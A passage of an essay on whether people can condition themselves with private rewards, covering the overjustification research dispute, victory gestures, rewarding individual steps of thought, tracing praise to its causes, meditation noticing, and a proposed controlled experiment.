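Psychologists have argued ever since about how general the effect is. In 1994 Judy Cameron and David Pierce combined 96 experiments and concluded that rewards don't usually reduce interest in a task, except for a small reduction when people expect a material reward just for doing it. In 1999 Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 experiments and found that expected material rewards reduced the time people later chose to spend on an activity by about a third of a standard deviation, while praise increased it. They objected that the earlier analysis had included dull tasks, in which people had little initial interest. In 2001 Cameron,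 Pierce and a colleague replied that dull tasks matter too, and found that rewards increased people's interest in them.

Both sides of the dispute find some harm when people expect a material reward for something they already enjoy. The effect is therefore a poor objection to candy for homework that someone hates, but a better one to candy for thinking about problems they like. Most of this research, however, concerns rewards from other people rather than rewards people give themselves.

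### The fist pump and the tiger

Alexander's friend then told him that her class now taught a "victory gesture" instead of candy. As soon as someone sits down to work, they pump their fist, shout "YEAH!" and picture a success such as graduating with honours. The gesture is quick, and its supporters say it is less likely than candy to replace the person's own interest in the work.

Alexander wasn't convinced that speed mattered, because alcohol takes a while to take effect and drinkers still learn to leave the house and go to the bar. A reader replied that part of the reward is immediate, because the craving eases as soon as the drinker gets the drink. Under the temporal difference rule, value can also spread back from the drink to the bar and the front door, so each step is rewarded soon after it happens.

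Alexander's main objection is that evolution would have prevented people from reinforcing their own behavior with feelings they can produce at will. He imagines a caveman with this ability who meets a sabre-toothed tiger. Fear is unpleasant and happiness is pleasant, so the caveman learns to feel happy instead of afraid, and the tiger eats him.

Divia thought this misunderstood conditioning. The tiger evokes the caveman's fear, so he doesn't try fear out to see whether he likes it. He learns to run away because that gets rid of the tiger and the fear. The fear would change only if the tiger came to predict something different.

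The commenter gwern replied that people and other animals give themselves pleasure by masturbating, so evolution evidently hasn't ruled out self-reward. Alexander answered that masturbation isn't purely mental, and that some people struggle to stop, whereas nobody seems addicted to victory gestures. As gwern pointed out, pumping a fist isn't purely mental either. But Alexander's second point is a good one, because a reward that people can have at any time and rarely bother to take is probably weak.

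The tiger argument works better against pleasure that people can switch on regardless of what is happening than against pleasure that depends on an honest judgement. Divia said she used the feeling of "yay, I'm doing the thing I thought would work!", which she couldn't easily have about something she thought was failing. If private pleasure couldn't reinforce anything, Alexander's own Swahili example would fail too, because it depends on a pleasant daydream making a thought come back.

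Some experimental evidence suggests that imagined events can act as consequences. In *Differential conditioning using covert stimuli* (1973), people named numbers between 0 and 100. The experimenter cued one group to imagine a pleasant scene after any number ending in 1, 2 or 3, and an unpleasant scene after any number ending in 7, 8 or 9. For the other group, the scenes were swapped. The rates at which people named these numbers changed significantly. But the experimenter decided when to cue each scene, and as in Greenspoon's experiments, people may have worked out which numbers the experimenter wanted.

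Alexander planned to try the gesture anyway, because it took little effort and might help a lot, but he remarked that if it worked that well, the first person to get it right should have taken over the world. One of his readers had tried conditioning herself to diet, work and tidy up, and had given up on all three. Another said it helped somewhat with ugh fields.

### Rewarding the step between two thoughts

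A candy bar given for an hour of homework rewards the whole hour, which may include both good and bad thinking. A blogger writing as SquirrelInHell tried to reward thinking more precisely with a technique called "tuning your cognitive strategies". Here a cognitive strategy is a pattern in how one thought leads to the next, and so a small process that generates thoughts.

SquirrelInHell describes how people ordinarily improve their thinking as a chain:

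strategy → thought → action → reward or punishment

The result of an action gives only indirect information about the strategy behind it. People can bring the reward closer to the strategy by feeling pleased with a good idea before acting on it. The technique is meant to bring it closer still, so that the reward follows the strategy itself.

To practise, a person picks a small puzzle outside their field and watches their thoughts as they work on it. They try to notice at least two thoughts in a row, ideally within a second, and then ask what kind of step led from one to the other. If the step was useful, they let themselves have a little "oh, nice!" reaction. SquirrelInHell warns against forcing or policing the thoughts.

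In a well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost £1.10 together, and the bat costs £1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost?

| Thought | Next thought | The step between them | Reaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The question | "10p" | Take the first number that comes | None |
| "10p" | "That was suspiciously easy" | Doubt a quick answer | "Oh, nice!" |
| "That was suspiciously easy" | "The bat would be £1.10, so £1.20 in all" | Try the answer out | "Oh, nice!" |
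| "£1.20 in all" | "10p too much, so take 5p off each" | Use the error to correct the answer | "Oh, nice!" |

The ball costs 5p. A reward for solving the puzzle would have come at the end and could have strengthened any of these steps, or just the answer "5p". The small reactions are tied to particular steps, and the person could have had them even after an arithmetic mistake.

People who reward their own thinking are trying to give themselves process feedback, but they may misjudge which thinking is good. In the earlier example, someone thought carefully about 30 per cent of questions, and rewarding right answers gave an average push of 0.042 towards careful thinking. Suppose this person now rewards steps that feel clever, and so approves of 60 per cent of their careful thinking but 80 per cent of their guesses. The average approval is 0.3 × 0.60 + 0.7 × 0.80 = 0.74, so the push is 0.3 ×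 (0.60 − 0.74) = −0.042. Their approval would push them towards guessing by the same amount that rewarding right answers pushed them towards careful thinking.

Timing is another difficulty. The person has to remember a step and judge it before feeling pleased, so the pleasure comes closest to the remembering and judging, and may mainly reinforce the habit of looking back over one's thoughts. SquirrelInHell would welcome this, since the instructions include rewarding the step that leads a person to notice their thinking. But someone could get better at noticing good steps without taking them more often.

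The evidence for the technique is users' own accounts. The LessWrong member who republished the instructions has practised it for seven years and taught it in workshops. In three groups of about 20 people, roughly a quarter reported a noticeable benefit, but in about three smaller groups most people didn't seem to learn it. When he asked a few people whether he seemed smarter than before, they told him "a bit maybe". Another user practised it for four months and got some indirect benefits but no visible direct ones.

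In one example of what he learned, the republisher spent 30 minutes planning an elaborate series of tests, and the first one failed in a very simple way. He concluded that it is better to run easy tests first. He could put this useful lesson into words and follow it deliberately, so the "oh, nice!" need not have conditioned anything. He isn't sure that attending to the steps between thoughts works better than just watching the thoughts. He cautions that the exercise can lead people to more intensive attempts to change their own minds, which can be harmful, and advises anyone who feels that something is off to stop.

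### Tracing praise back to its source

Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, uses a related practice after a reward has arrived. In his example, his friend John compliments something he has written. Turner's automatic thought might be that it feels good because John complimented him, and he thinks this would train him to seek approval. So he considers what led to the compliment. John liked the piece because it had new ideas and explained them clearly, and it had new ideas because Turner had thought carefully that spring and had stopped to question a claim that confused him. Turner dwells on these causes while he still feels pleased.

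Turner says he started the practice on a hunch and has no tight argument that it redirects the credit. It does offer a way around the delay that troubled Thorndike, because it brings the earlier thinking back to mind when the reward arrives. But the pleasure then comes right after a memory of careful thinking, so it might make him remember his careful thinking more often, or describe his successes more flatteringly, without making him think carefully next time.

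The practice also depends on identifying the causes correctly. John might have liked the piece because it agreed with him. Someone who looks for the causes of only their successes is especially likely to credit a habit that produces just as many failures.

### Welcoming the moment of noticing

Some meditation teachers recommend rewarding the moment when a meditator realises that their mind has wandered from the breath. Many people get annoyed with themselves at this point. In *The Mind Illuminated* (2015), John Yates, who taught under the name Culadasa, advises them to appreciate the moment instead, because the wandering is already over and annoyance would make them less likely to notice the next time.

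Malcolm, a reader of *Can You Condition Yourself?*, had tried the same idea on a bad habit. He used to pick his nose without realising it, partly because he found it embarrassing to think about. He started pumping his fist and saying "YES!" whenever he noticed the urge or caught himself at any stage. He began to notice earlier, often when his hand had only started to move, and the habit almost disappeared within a day. It partly returned after he stopped practising. He thought the method worked a little differently from Skinner's conditioning of pigeons, more like a game in which he scored a point each time he noticed.

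In theory, taking pleasure in noticing that the mind has wandered could also reinforce the wandering. A meditator can notice wandering only after it starts, so the pleasure follows both. The noticing is closer in time to the pleasure and should be reinforced more, but the meditator might still come to have more stray thoughts.

The number of times a meditator notices her mind wandering doesn't show how long it wandered. Suppose a beginner's mind wanders for 12 minutes of a 20-minute session and she notices three times. A month later, she notices six times, but her mind wanders for only six minutes. To estimate how much of the session she spends distracted, researchers would need to interrupt her at random moments and ask where her attention was, as well as having her signal whenever she noticed it had wandered.

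### Designing a fair test

A test of these techniques has to separate the effect of private pleasure from the effects of advice, attention and hope. Telling people to celebrate whenever they doubt a quick answer also tells them that doubting quick answers is a good idea. Researchers could therefore assign people at random to four groups, all of which practise the same puzzles:

| Group | Learns that doubting quick answers helps | When they celebrate |
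| --- | --- | --- |
| Celebration after doubt | Yes | After doubting a quick answer |
| Celebration at random | Yes | When a tone sounds at an unrelated moment |
| Advice only | Yes | Never |
| Practice only | No | Never |

Everyone would press a key whenever they noticed themselves doubting an answer, so that all four groups paid equal attention to their doubts. If the people who celebrate after doubting later doubt more often than those who celebrate at random, the timing of the pleasure matters, as it should if reinforcement is at work. If all three groups that got the advice do equally well, and better than the practice group, the advice explains the benefit.

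Hope is harder to equalise, because people who learn a special technique expect more from it. In *Role of Expectancy Factors in Behavioral Self-Control Therapies*, Ingram and Goldstein (1978) taught Homme's method to two groups of students who wanted to smoke less, telling one group that it was 80 per cent effective and the other that it was 15 per cent effective. A new test could vary expectations in the same way within each of the four groups. Given the studies by Hayes and colleagues, it should also vary whether anyone else knows what a person is trying to improve.

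The outcome should be visible and not depend on people's opinion of their own thinking. The puzzles could include a button that checks an answer after a few seconds' wait, much as the spider game made players give something up to look at a location. The quick answer should be correct on some puzzles, since a person who doubts everything hasn't learned to think well. The main test should come weeks later, with new puzzles in what looks like an unrelated study.

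The groups would need many more people than a workshop has. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly 16/d² people in each, where d is the size of the difference in standard deviations. That means about 64 people per group for a medium effect of 0.5, and about 180 for an effect of 0.3.

Even then, nobody could be certain that the celebrations felt good. A participant can pump a fist and feel only embarrassment, and the researchers who asked people to imagine scenes after naming numbers noted that what people imagined was hard to measure. It would help a little to ask participants, after some of the celebrations, how pleased they felt. If those who felt more pleasure didn't change any more than the others, the pleasure probably wasn't what taught them.
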